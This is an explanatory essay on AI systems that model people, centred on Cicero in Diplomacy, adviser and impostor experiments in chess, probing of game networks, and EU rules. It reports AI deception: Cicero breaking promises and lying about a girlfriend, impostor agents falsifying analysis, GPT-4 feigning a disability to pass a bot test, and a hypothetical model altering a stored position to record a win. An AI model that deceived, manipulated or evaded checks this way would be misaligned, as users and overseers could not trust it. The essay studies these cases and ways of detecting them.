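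Manipulation is the third concern. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that does one could produce a system that does the other. In the trust game, for example, the selfish and fair adversaries used the same learner model and chose from the same five repayments. The researchers rewarded the selfish adversary for its own earnings and penalized the fair one for any gap between the players. That difference was enough to turn a fair partner into an exploitative one. But the researchers made the change deliberately and retrained the adversary, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary bug would have the same effect.

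### Why people are hard to leave out

The same post gives several reasons why its proposal is difficult. Many useful tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want. Chess is unusual because its rules specify the whole task. It also isn't obvious how someone would use even a superb theorem prover to bring about a good future. Modelling human thought may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks. Carroll and colleagues' study supports this last point on a small scale, since even a crude human model improved teamwork.

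Abstract tasks can also reveal something about the people who set them. A transport network has to suit its passengers, and a collection of puzzles reflects its makers' interests. This makes it hard to say when a system is free of human information. One measure is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Even AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, had a good deal of mutual information with professional players because it often chose the same moves. They probably overlapped because both were looking for good moves.

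Garrabrant later discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had also worked on the Overcooked study. Bensinger (2021) published the conversation as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. An audience member raised this difficulty and suggested subtracting the information that the system and people share through physics and other background facts. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was not the right test, and said the right concept might not exist yet.

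Shah mainly argued that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, and less on the source of its feedback. Garrabrant replied that overseers who judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers will teach it a lot about themselves. Shah agreed for some tasks. He guessed that such oversight might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but would add only about 1% to what a sales or marketing system learns, since that system has to model people anyway. He said he had made up the first number, and no experiment described here measures either effect.

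Developers therefore have to choose between two risks. If they judge only the system's answers, it may reach them by reasoning that nobody understands, but if they also judge the reasoning, the system learns about its judges. By then, Garrabrant had come to base his case for avoiding human models on what overseers can detect. He thought they might eventually be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether it is modeling people for a legitimate purpose or trying to manipulate them.

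Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought the alternative unlikely to work, though he favoured steering AI towards subjects such as physics and engineering and away from sales. He agreed that a somewhat superhuman science system would be safer without a model of humans, because it would be unlikely to deceive people successfully. He worried more about a far more capable system. If its goals required resources, it would have a reason to learn about the people who controlled those resources, and it might do so quickly.

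## Adding language and general knowledge

The program that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to steer people's choices could influence them only through smiling and sad faces. Language gives a program many more ways to influence people, because a sentence can be a promise, a request for a favour or a lie. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, was the first program to reach a human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and betray alliances by talking. Its designers built planning and talking as separate parts, which makes it fairly easy to see what language added.

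### Why self-play was not enough

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn, they first negotiate in private, two at a time, and can make agreements that aren't binding. Then they all submit their orders at once. A unit can support another player's unit. Two units with equal support usually block each other, so a player without allies makes little progress.

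Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that programs that train only with copies of themselves can settle on habits that no human ally would understand. One of their earlier self-play programs was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did badly against several people, even when nobody could talk. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in their simulated kitchens.

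Meta therefore started from records of 125,261 games that people had played on the site webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, with about 12.9 million messages in all. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained first on internet text, then on these messages.

### From a prediction to a message

During each negotiation, Cicero went through five steps:

1. It predicted what every player would do.
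2. It chose its own best orders, given those predictions.
3. It turned the plan into an "intent", a list of orders for itself and for the player it was talking to.
4. Its language model wrote candidate messages that fitted the intent.
5. Filters rejected the bad ones.

The predictions began with a network that imitated people. From the board and the conversation between two players, it estimated how likely each possible set of orders was. But players lie, and imitation can also pick up accidental links between words and orders. Cicero corrected the estimates with a method called piKL, which assumes that each player i wants a good result but also tends to act as people usually do. The player's policy πᵢ maximises

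uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected result when the others follow their predicted policies π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is the imitation network's estimate, called the anchor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The number λ sets how much a departure from human habit costs. In each round of the calculation, piKL gives an action a the probability

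π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the value of that action to the player. It then averages the rounds, so that the prediction for each player takes the others into account.

Suppose England has promised to support Cicero. Judging by the conversation, the imitation network gives England an 80% chance of keeping its word and a 20% chance of attacking. Keeping the promise is worth 0.3 to England and attacking is worth 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

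| λ | Predicted chance that England attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |

The larger λ is, the more the prediction relies on what England said and the less on what England stands to gain. Cicero never had to classify a message as honest or deceptive.

Negotiations are private, so Cicero also had to track what each player could know. When it arranged an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's moves by assuming that the victim had not heard about the plan.

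Cicero chose its own orders by maximizing u + λ log τ, where u is an action's expected value, τ is the probability the imitation network assigns to it, and λ was set to only 0.003. Suppose the network predicts that a person who had made Cicero's promises would keep them 80% of the time and commit one particular betrayal 1% of the time. The betrayal's penalty relative to keeping the promises is then 0.003 × log 80, or about 0.013. If values are shares of the final score, Cicero chooses the betrayal once it raises Cicero's expected share by more than about 1.3 percentage points. The conversation therefore affected Cicero's predictions about other players much more than it constrained Cicero's own orders.

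### Choosing what to say

An intent contained the orders that Cicero planned to give and a set of orders for the other player. Cicero first listed orders that the other player might accept, because they were good for that player or likely given the conversation, and then chose the set that was best for itself. The researchers had trained the language model to write messages from intents by labelling each message in the old games with the orders it implied.

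Experts then judged messages that the model wrote for 126 game situations. When the model was given only the conversation, 62% of its messages fitted the state of the game and 76% fitted Cicero's plan. When it was also given the board and the intent, these figures rose to 87% and 93%.

The filters caught many of the remaining mistakes. A set of 16 classifiers detected 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. A second filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent. A third recalculated all the predictions as if Cicero had sent the message, and rejected the message if Cicero's planned orders were then worth less. This filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to its target, but it also selected messages for their effect on people. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the filter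 favours messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent."

Cicero's language model could produce almost any sentence, but its planner covered only armies and fleets. The planner accounted for a message's effect on the current turn's orders but not on later relations between the players. No part of the program could choose a sentence for its possible effects outside the game.

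### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. A player's share is proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they hold, so a player with 12 centres gets four times as much as one with 6. Seven equal players would get 14.3% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

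The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players in these games that they were facing a program. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. In the team's earlier games without conversation, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The researchers told everyone afterwards. Only one player had mentioned a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

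### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta promoted "its use of honesty" as a strength. Team member Mike Lewis was more careful, describing Cicero as "designed to never intentionally backstab" but adding that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

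Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception* after going through the transcripts. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In the same game it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

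Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack before it promised to help. The LessWrong post *we need to talk about cicero* considers how the promise could still have followed Meta's rule that each message must match Cicero's plan at the moment of sending. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so it could have intended to defend England just long enough to say so. The post calls this reading absurd as an account of honesty, since an intention that lasts a few seconds is no use to the person relying on it.

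The rule also didn't require Cicero to warn its partners when its plans changed, even though people expect this from an honest partner. Bakhtin and colleagues describe nothing else that would have made Cicero do so. The filter that rejected messages likely to hurt Cicero's position would have made warnings less likely, because a warning helps the other player defend.

Some of the false statements may have simpler causes. In testing, the filter missed about a third of contradictions, so Cicero probably sent some messages that never matched any plan. The girlfriend remark had nothing to do with orders. Cicero could make small talk, as Meta advertised, and had learned it from people who have phones and girlfriends. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, but that doesn't show that the planner chose it for this purpose.

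Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the program to have beliefs or intentions, and it also covers Pluribus's bluffs, which equilibrium calculations alone can produce. It is a sensible definition for studying what a program does to people, but it groups very different acts together. Poker players agree to face bluffs and Diplomacy players expect broken promises, but the people in the league had not agreed to be misled about whether they were talking to a person.

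One alternative is to change the rules of negotiation. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy programs that negotiate joint plans as binding contracts. A program can't break such a contract, regardless of how it came to sign. This only works where something enforces the contract, and nothing does in ordinary Diplomacy.

### How much did the talking help?

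Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often or whether it won by doing so. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured both in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each. Cicero played the remaining powers and won 20 of the games.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded everyone's planned orders before the negotiation. A suggestion succeeded if it appeared in the other player's final orders and had not been part of that player's plan. People and Cicero made suggestions in about the same share of their messages, roughly 8%, but people succeeded more often:

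| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages from old games, and the margin of error included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies of Cicero are hard to persuade, so talking may achieve more with people. Still, both results suggest that Cicero won mainly by choosing good orders.

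Cicero also seems to have broken fewer promises than people did. An automatic detector flagged 0.76% of its messages to people as broken commitments, compared with 1.5% of the messages that people sent each other. These figures are rough, because about half of the detector's flags were wrong and it could not recognise a false offer of alliance that named no particular move. They don't contradict Park and colleagues, because a program that rarely lies can still win a game through a single lie.

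The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, and spotted only five of the 45 that people admitted telling one another. They were much better at recognising Cicero, now that they knew a program was playing. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, they scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. Cicero therefore passed as human in the league partly because nobody had a reason to look for a program.

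Brown and colleagues point out that the same technique could help a program teach someone a skill or cheat them out of money. A developer would have to replace the orders in the intents with steps for teaching or cheating, and supply a model of how people respond. Cicero could not make this change itself, because its planner had no action for it.

### A chess engine that gives advice

An engine can mislead someone without using language. If it only suggests moves, its outputs are the same legal moves as before, but a person now decides whether to play them. If the engine's score depends on the result, it benefits when the person trusts its suggestions.

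In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed using chess to study untrustworthy advisers. They define an oracle as a program that can affect the world only through messages. In their setup, a chess player receives advice from an oracle much stronger than either player. The oracle may be friendly and try to help the player win, or hostile and try to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which kind of oracle is giving the advice.

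Because training takes millions of games, the oracles would first learn by advising another program and could then advise people. To measure their influence, the player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could afterwards only keep that move or switch to a suggested one.

A hostile oracle has to find moves that look good to the player but turn out badly later. Whether a move looks good depends on how people see chess, so the oracle can't work this out from the rules alone. A friendly oracle also has to predict how its moves will look, because the best move sometimes looks bizarre and a suspicious player would reject it. Training either oracle to be effective therefore also trains it to predict what people find convincing, the combination that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

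A player should sometimes follow an adviser that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which. A player who guesses has a 10% chance of finding it, while one who follows an adviser that is 15% likely to be friendly has a 15% chance. A chess player in a nearly lost position faces a similar choice, so the experiment would be a poor test of trust in such positions.

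Good advice can sometimes prove that an oracle is friendly. Suppose the player opens two doors and gets advice before each. One door hides a prize worth 10, another hides a prize worth 3, and the rest are empty. Miller and colleagues give no amounts, so these are only for illustration. A hostile oracle would never point to the larger prize first, because it would give the player 10 to gain trust that it could then use to keep at most 3 from the player. An oracle that does point there first must therefore be friendly. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types of oracle behave differently.

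In a second version of the game, a trap takes 100 from the player, but only if it is behind the second door they open. The hostile oracle can let the player win the 10 first, because the player will then trust it and open the door to the trap. A friendly oracle can't prove that it is friendly, because a hostile one would copy whatever it did. Chess seems closer to this version, because one terrible move can throw away any advantage. But a hostile chess adviser that gives good advice for too long risks letting the player reach a position they can win alone.

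Miller and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warned that the method could produce dangerous advice in other fields. For example, a hostile oracle that helps design bridges in a simulation would learn to hide fatal flaws, and somebody might later mistake one of its designs for a sound one.

### Impostors in a team of chess players

In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested deceptive chess advice with language models in place of people. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against Stockfish set to a rating of 2200. Each turn, a full-strength Stockfish offered them four moves of different quality without revealing which was best. Each agent analysed one move, read the others' analyses, recommended a move and voted.

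In some games, one agent was an impostor. Its instructions were to analyse its move honestly in private, publish the opposite verdict with an invented justification, and then argue for a move that was weak but not bad enough to arouse suspicion. An automated search improved these instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that did the most damage and escaped detection.

The researchers scored the final position of each game in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A single agent playing alone had a median of 0. These are the medians for teams, over 20 games in each condition:

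| Team | No warning | Warned that there might be an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest player | +91 | +64 |
| One impostor, early instructions | −116 | +72 |
| One impostor, improved instructions | −284.5 | +145 |

A weak player set the team back by about one pawn, while an impostor with the improved instructions set it back by nearly five. The team could outvote bad analysis but had much more trouble with good analysis that an impostor had falsified.

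Warning the agents helped when there was an impostor and did harm when there was none. Honest agents accused each other, and some concluded that they must be the impostor themselves. Le Mercier and colleagues advise against such warnings, but their figures suggest that the choice depends on how likely an impostor is. A warning lost about 150 centipawns without an impostor and gained about 190 or 430 with one. Treating these medians as averages, which is only a rough guide, a warning helps on balance once the chance of an impostor exceeds a threshold somewhere between a quarter and a half.

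A separate detector did better. The researchers trained a small language model to read the discussion and estimate how likely each agent was to be the impostor. When the detector passed these estimates to the agents, the team facing the improved impostor reached +30.5. When it silently removed any agent it rated above 50%, the team reached +262, about as good as a team without an impostor. But the removal test was easier, because the impostor was the same agent throughout those games, whereas in the others the role could pass to a different agent every turn.

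The detector's estimates confused the agents even when the estimates were correct. In teams with no impostor, the detector nearly always reported that nobody looked suspicious, and some agents took this as proof that their teammates were right about chess. Honest agents who had backed the best move against the majority gave up that move 31% of the time without the report and 85% of the time with it.

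Attackers also adapt to detectors, as they do to defences for Go engines. A simple detector based on pairs of words scored 0.99 out of 1 against the early impostors and 0.02 against the later ones. Le Mercier and colleagues' detector can adjust to a new strategy from 20 labelled examples, but somebody first has to catch and label the impostor's messages.

The study used one language model and few games, and the impostors lied because they were told to. It shows how much deceptive advice can harm a team of programs, but it does not show how often such programs would deceive without being told to, or whether people would be as easy to fool.

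### When the player knows about more than the game

Gemini, which SIMA 2 also builds on, is a general model that has learned about chess among many other things. In such systems, unlike in Cicero, the same model can produce both the plans and the dialogue, so a plan can include anything the model can describe.

General models can lie to win social deduction games, in which some players have a secret role and the others try to find them. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Aidan O'Gara (2023) in which GPT-4 "killed" other players and convinced the survivors that it was innocent. Le Mercier and colleagues cite Pedro Curvo's simulation *The Traitors* (2025), in which agents came to lie strategically without being explicitly told to. But these games reward lying, so they are better evidence that models can deceive than that they tend to do so elsewhere.

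General models may also adjust their answers to suit the user. Park and colleagues report that chatbots tend to agree with users whether or not the user is right, and that they give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. A chess adviser with this habit might praise a beginner's losing plan. It would then be failing at its task, even though nobody had asked it to deceive and it gained no advantage in the game.

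The instruction "win this game" therefore means something different to a general model than to an engine. An engine compares legal moves. A general model has read about chess, and also about cheating, software, referees and people who resign when they are frightened. If it can use a computer as well, it may have several ways to obtain a recorded win. Here is an invented example, with an opponent that is much too strong:

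| Plan | Chance of a recorded win | Can a chess engine represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Play the best legal moves | 2% | Yes |
| Persuade the opponent's operator to resign | 10% | No |
| Change the stored position | 95% | No |

If only the recorded result counts, the third plan is best. The evolved tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents needed luck to find such a trick. A general model could work out the trick in advance, because its training text contains the necessary facts. It would still need access to the stored position and a reason to prefer a recorded win to a fair game. Its training or instructions may give it good reasons not to cheat, which an ordinary engine never needs.

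Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off assumes the robot can predict that an operator might switch it off. AlphaZero could not predict this, but a model with general knowledge can. To resist, it would also need suitable tools and a goal that gives it a reason to.

Some systems have already used means that went beyond the task as people understood it. Park and colleagues report that GPT-4 pretended to have a vision disability to get a person to solve an online test that screens out bots. They also describe digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" during a test meant to remove those that reproduced too fast. Like the tic-tac-toe program, the organisms did not need to know why their trick worked, whereas GPT-4's lie depended on knowledge of why a person might need such help.

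A later survey with a similar title, *AI Deception* (2025), claims that systems with enough ability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. "Inevitably" is too strong for the evidence from these games. Cicero had both the ability and the incentive in every game, yet the detector flagged fewer than one in a hundred of its messages to people. The claim is also hard to refute, because someone can always say that an honest system has not yet encountered the right trigger.

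Developers can remove some of these options by limiting what a general model can do. Le Mercier and colleagues' agents could only vote for one of four legal moves, so they could not alter the position directly, whatever they knew about computers. This limit did not stop the impostors, because they only needed their teammates to read their messages.

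## How a change to a game-playing program is assessed

Nobody can list everything a general language model has learned, but if the model can only vote for one of four legal moves, a tester can list everything it can do. The tester does not need to understand the network, only to work out what the program can output and what happens to that output next.

### Listing the outputs

AlphaZero chooses each output from a fixed list of 4,672 moves and resignation. A program with a short list can still do a great deal by producing outputs in sequence. For example, a Go program could spell out a threat over several moves, and a language model can write almost anything by picking each piece of text from a fixed list.

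The code that receives a program's output sets the real limit on what the program can do. If that code accepts legal chess moves and discards everything else, the program can only play chess through it, however much it has learned about other things. The tester therefore has to check what each output does in the software that reads it. In the tic-tac-toe tournament, the distant move was only a pair of numbers, and the damage happened in the opponents' memory. Testers can find such faults with little effort by sending the receiving software the largest and strangest outputs on the list.

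Assessors can easily overlook that the length of a program's pauses is also an output if opponents can see the clock. A program that controls its own thinking time and learns from games against people could learn to pause before it sets a trap.

A complete list of the actions available to a program shows what the program cannot do directly, but not which of those actions it will take. An engine that tries to win has the same list as one that keeps games close so that customers play longer.

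### The same program with and without the model

A tester can measure what an addition does by running the program with and without it and keeping everything else the same, including the amount of computation. Opponent models often need extra computation, which can improve play by itself. Wang and colleagues checked for this by giving a larger search to the version of their KataGo attacker that used less computation.

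Small effects take many games to detect. Suppose an engine wins 50% of its games without the model and 55% with it, and there are no draws. If each version plays n games, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n), so the 5-point gain reaches twice its standard error only when each version has played 800 games.

Rare harms are even harder to assess. If a harm occurs in none of n independent games, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand games without an incident could therefore mean a rate of 0.3%, which would be 3,000 incidents in the million games that Leela's odds bots have played.

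If a network trained alongside a model, a fair comparison needs a second network that trained without it, because switching off the model before a match does not undo its effects on training. Training runs also differ by chance, so one network of each kind may not be enough.

Two additions can be harmless separately and harmful together. In the earlier off-switch example, planned deception needed both a false report and a model of the operator, so testing each addition alone would have missed it. Finding it requires four versions of the engine: one with neither addition, two with one addition each, and one with both.

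### Attackers and volunteers

A trained attacker can find failures that ordinary opponents miss for years, as happened with KataGo. Failing to find any is weaker evidence than finding one, because a longer training run or a different starting point might have succeeded.

Attackers also find only the kind of failure that their training rewards. An attacker trained to win games will not look for ways to make a program reveal another customer's playing habits unless the tester rewards that too. To estimate how much exploitability an opponent model adds to an engine, the tester can train one attacker against the version with the model and another, with the same resources, against the version without it, then compare their results. Each attacker should play long series of games, so that it has a chance to fake a habit and then exploit the way the engine adjusts to it.

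Measuring effects on people requires volunteers, as in the experiments that used smiling faces to steer people's choices. The tester should assign volunteers at random to the two versions of the program and decide in advance what to measure. With 150 people in each group, the difference between two proportions near one half has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss an effect that changes the decision of one player in twenty. Results from adult volunteers who play for an hour are also poor evidence about children, or about people who face the same program every day for months.

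Telling volunteers in a trial that they are playing against a program may change how they behave, as Cicero's developers expected, but misleading them is itself one of the harms the trial might need to measure.

### Reading a network with a probe

These tests examine a program from the outside. A tester with access to a neural network can also read its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. The activations have no labels, and the standard tool for finding out what information they hold is a linear probe.

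The tester runs the network on many positions for which the answer is already known, such as whether a certain square is empty, and records the activations of one layer. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P = softmax(A · W)

A is the list of activations, and W is a table with one column of weights for each answer. Training adjusts only W, not the network.

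Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe classifies a player as strong or weak. Its weights for "strong" are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5, or 1.5. Its weights for "weak" are −0.5 and 1, so the score is −2. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "strong" a probability of 97%.

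The probe is deliberately limited to computing a weighted sum of the layer's values, so if it works on new games, the layer must already hold the information in an accessible form. The tester also trains a probe on a copy of the network with random weights, to see how well a probe can do without anything the network has learned.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes to study Othello-GPT, a language model that learned to continue sequences of legal moves in Othello. In this board game, players place black and white discs and turn over each other's. The model never received a picture of the board. A linear probe recovered the colour of the disc on each square poorly, but a more complex probe succeeded. When the researchers changed the model's activations to represent a different board, its moves changed to fit that board.

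Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probe had failed because of its labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn, and it represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the other player, instead of as black or white. Converting between the two descriptions requires swapping the answers after every move, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes weighted sums. A linear probe worked when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

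A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since the tester may have looked for it under the wrong description. A successful probe does not imply elaborate processing either. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could recover the board even from an Othello-GPT with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the earlier probing methods but reports more direct evidence for the same conclusion from a range of larger language models.

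### An estimate of skill that nobody added

Most work on Othello-GPT used randomly generated games, which contain no information about people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained language models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The models received only the moves in ordinary chess notation, without a board, rules or player ratings, and learned to predict the next character. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which has a rating of about 1300.

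A linear probe identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the model, it reached 74.7%, probably because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece.

Karvonen then trained a probe to tell whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the untrained copy. Leaving out the players in between made the task easier. When a probe estimated the rating itself, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained model. The trained model probably learned to estimate skill because strong and weak players make different moves, so the estimate improves its predictions.

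A probe can find information that plays no part in a network's decisions. To test whether the model used its estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers p that represents greater skill. Karvonen added it to the model's activations x during play:

x′ = x + αp

where α sets the size of the change. A negative α cut the model's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, although more than 98% of its moves were still legal. That alone might mean that the change had damaged the model, but a positive α made it play better. The effect was largest in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%.

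Random moves look like those of very weak players, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Without the change, the model seems to continue such a game as a weak player would.

The model learned to estimate skill without being programmed to do so. It is a very modest psychological model, since it represents one human trait and uses it to predict moves. Its training rewarded prediction rather than winning, so it did not reinforce exploiting people. But a developer who later trained the model to beat people would start with a network that could already estimate how well they play.

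AlphaZero played only itself in training, so learning about players' skill would have helped it much less than it would help a program trained on human games. The source of the training games therefore helps a tester decide what to look for. Human games contain information about the players even after a developer deletes their names and ratings.

This also affects comparisons of a program with and without a model. If a network receives a player's earlier moves, it may still form a rough estimate of the player's skill after the rating is removed from its inputs. Both versions then have some information about skill, so the difference between them understates how much that information matters. A tester can check for this by probing both versions for such an estimate.

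Karvonen could probe a network for player skill because Lichess records ratings. Testing whether a network had learned to recognise when a player was tired or upset would be hard, because Lichess does not record those states.

### Planning that remains without search

A network can keep some ability to plan after its operators switch off tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs that Leela's network looks ahead internally even without search.

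Their main method was activation patching, which measures how much a decision depends on one part of a network. They ran the network on a chess puzzle, and again on a slightly altered position that strongly affected its choice of move. They then repeated the first run, but replaced some activations with those from the second. If the network gave the winning move a lower probability, the original activations must have held information needed to choose it. This version of Leela has separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test one square at a time.

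The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker one could not. Each solution began with a move, a reply and a second move by the same player. The square where that second move would land was unusually important. Replacing the network's activations for that square in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. The equivalent fall was to about 37% for the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move landed.

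A probe could also predict the landing square of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. This probe compared pairs of squares, so it was slightly more complex than a linear one. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead and followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network can look up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, but that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

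Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can work out the right move and then play a different one. They applied the part of the network that chooses the move to the activations of earlier layers, to see which move the network would have played at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these positions. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

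Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers were too cautious. They pushed the activations away from cautious ideas such as king safety, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The experiment is also relevant to testing for opponent models. A probe may find an opponent model that doesn't show in the program's games because later layers override it. A small change to the network, or further training, might then bring that model into use.

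Probes and interventions together can show that a network holds some information and that this information affects its moves, at least in the positions tested. They do not show whether the network uses it for a legitimate purpose. Garrabrant doubted that overseers could ever distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses of models of people.

### How institutions separate narrow from general systems

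The best-known categories for AI systems depend on how many kinds of task a system can perform. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates systems by performance and generality. It places AlphaZero and Stockfish at the highest level of performance, "superhuman", but classifies both as narrow. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, so chess engines fall outside its scope. Adding a model of human error to a chess engine does not change either classification, because the engine still only plays chess.

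The European Union's AI Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has explained both definitions in non-binding guidelines.

Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include a chess program among their examples of systems outside this definition. The program uses minimax, a classical form of tree search, and a heuristic evaluation function, so it can assess positions without learning from data. AlphaZero is different because it was trained through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, which the guidelines count as an AI technique. The boundary is not sharp, since the guidelines also count some search methods as AI techniques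 and require each system to be judged separately.

Whether a program meets this definition depends more on how a developer builds an opponent model than on whether there is one. A minimax engine would probably stay outside the definition if a programmer wrote an error rate into it by hand, but adding a neural network that had learned the errors from Lichess games would probably bring it inside.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to play chess or video games, which does not qualify even with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, if it produces none of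 those outputs and is competent only at a narrow set of tasks.

The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Adding a chat channel could therefore matter under this rule, but Cicero would probably have fallen outside it. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers usually used for a model of that size in 2022. A model that can only negotiate in Diplomacy would also lack the required generality.

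Other parts of the Act apply to narrow systems. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This could cover a commercial version of Cicero. Article 5 bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm or are likely to. It also bans causing such harm by exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A poker program that targeted people in financial difficulty might break this rule, but modelling how they play would not break it by itself. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

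### A chess engine in five stages

Suppose a company starts with an engine like AlphaZero and makes five additions, each on top of the last. The table is the author's synthesis, not an established standard.

| Addition | What the program newly represents | What its outputs can newly affect | What training rewards | Most useful tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error model | How often opponents go wrong | Nothing beyond the game | Winning | Matches with and without the model; a trained attacker |
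| Player profile | One person's skill and habits | Nothing beyond the game | Winning against that person | The same matches; probes; attempts to identify the player |
| Camera and arm | The board area, hands and perhaps the operator | Objects and people within reach | Winning, and perhaps finishing quickly | Physical measurements; altered camera pictures; probes |
| Chat channel | What the player writes and how they respond | The player's beliefs and decisions | Winning, or perhaps time and money spent | A randomised trial with people |
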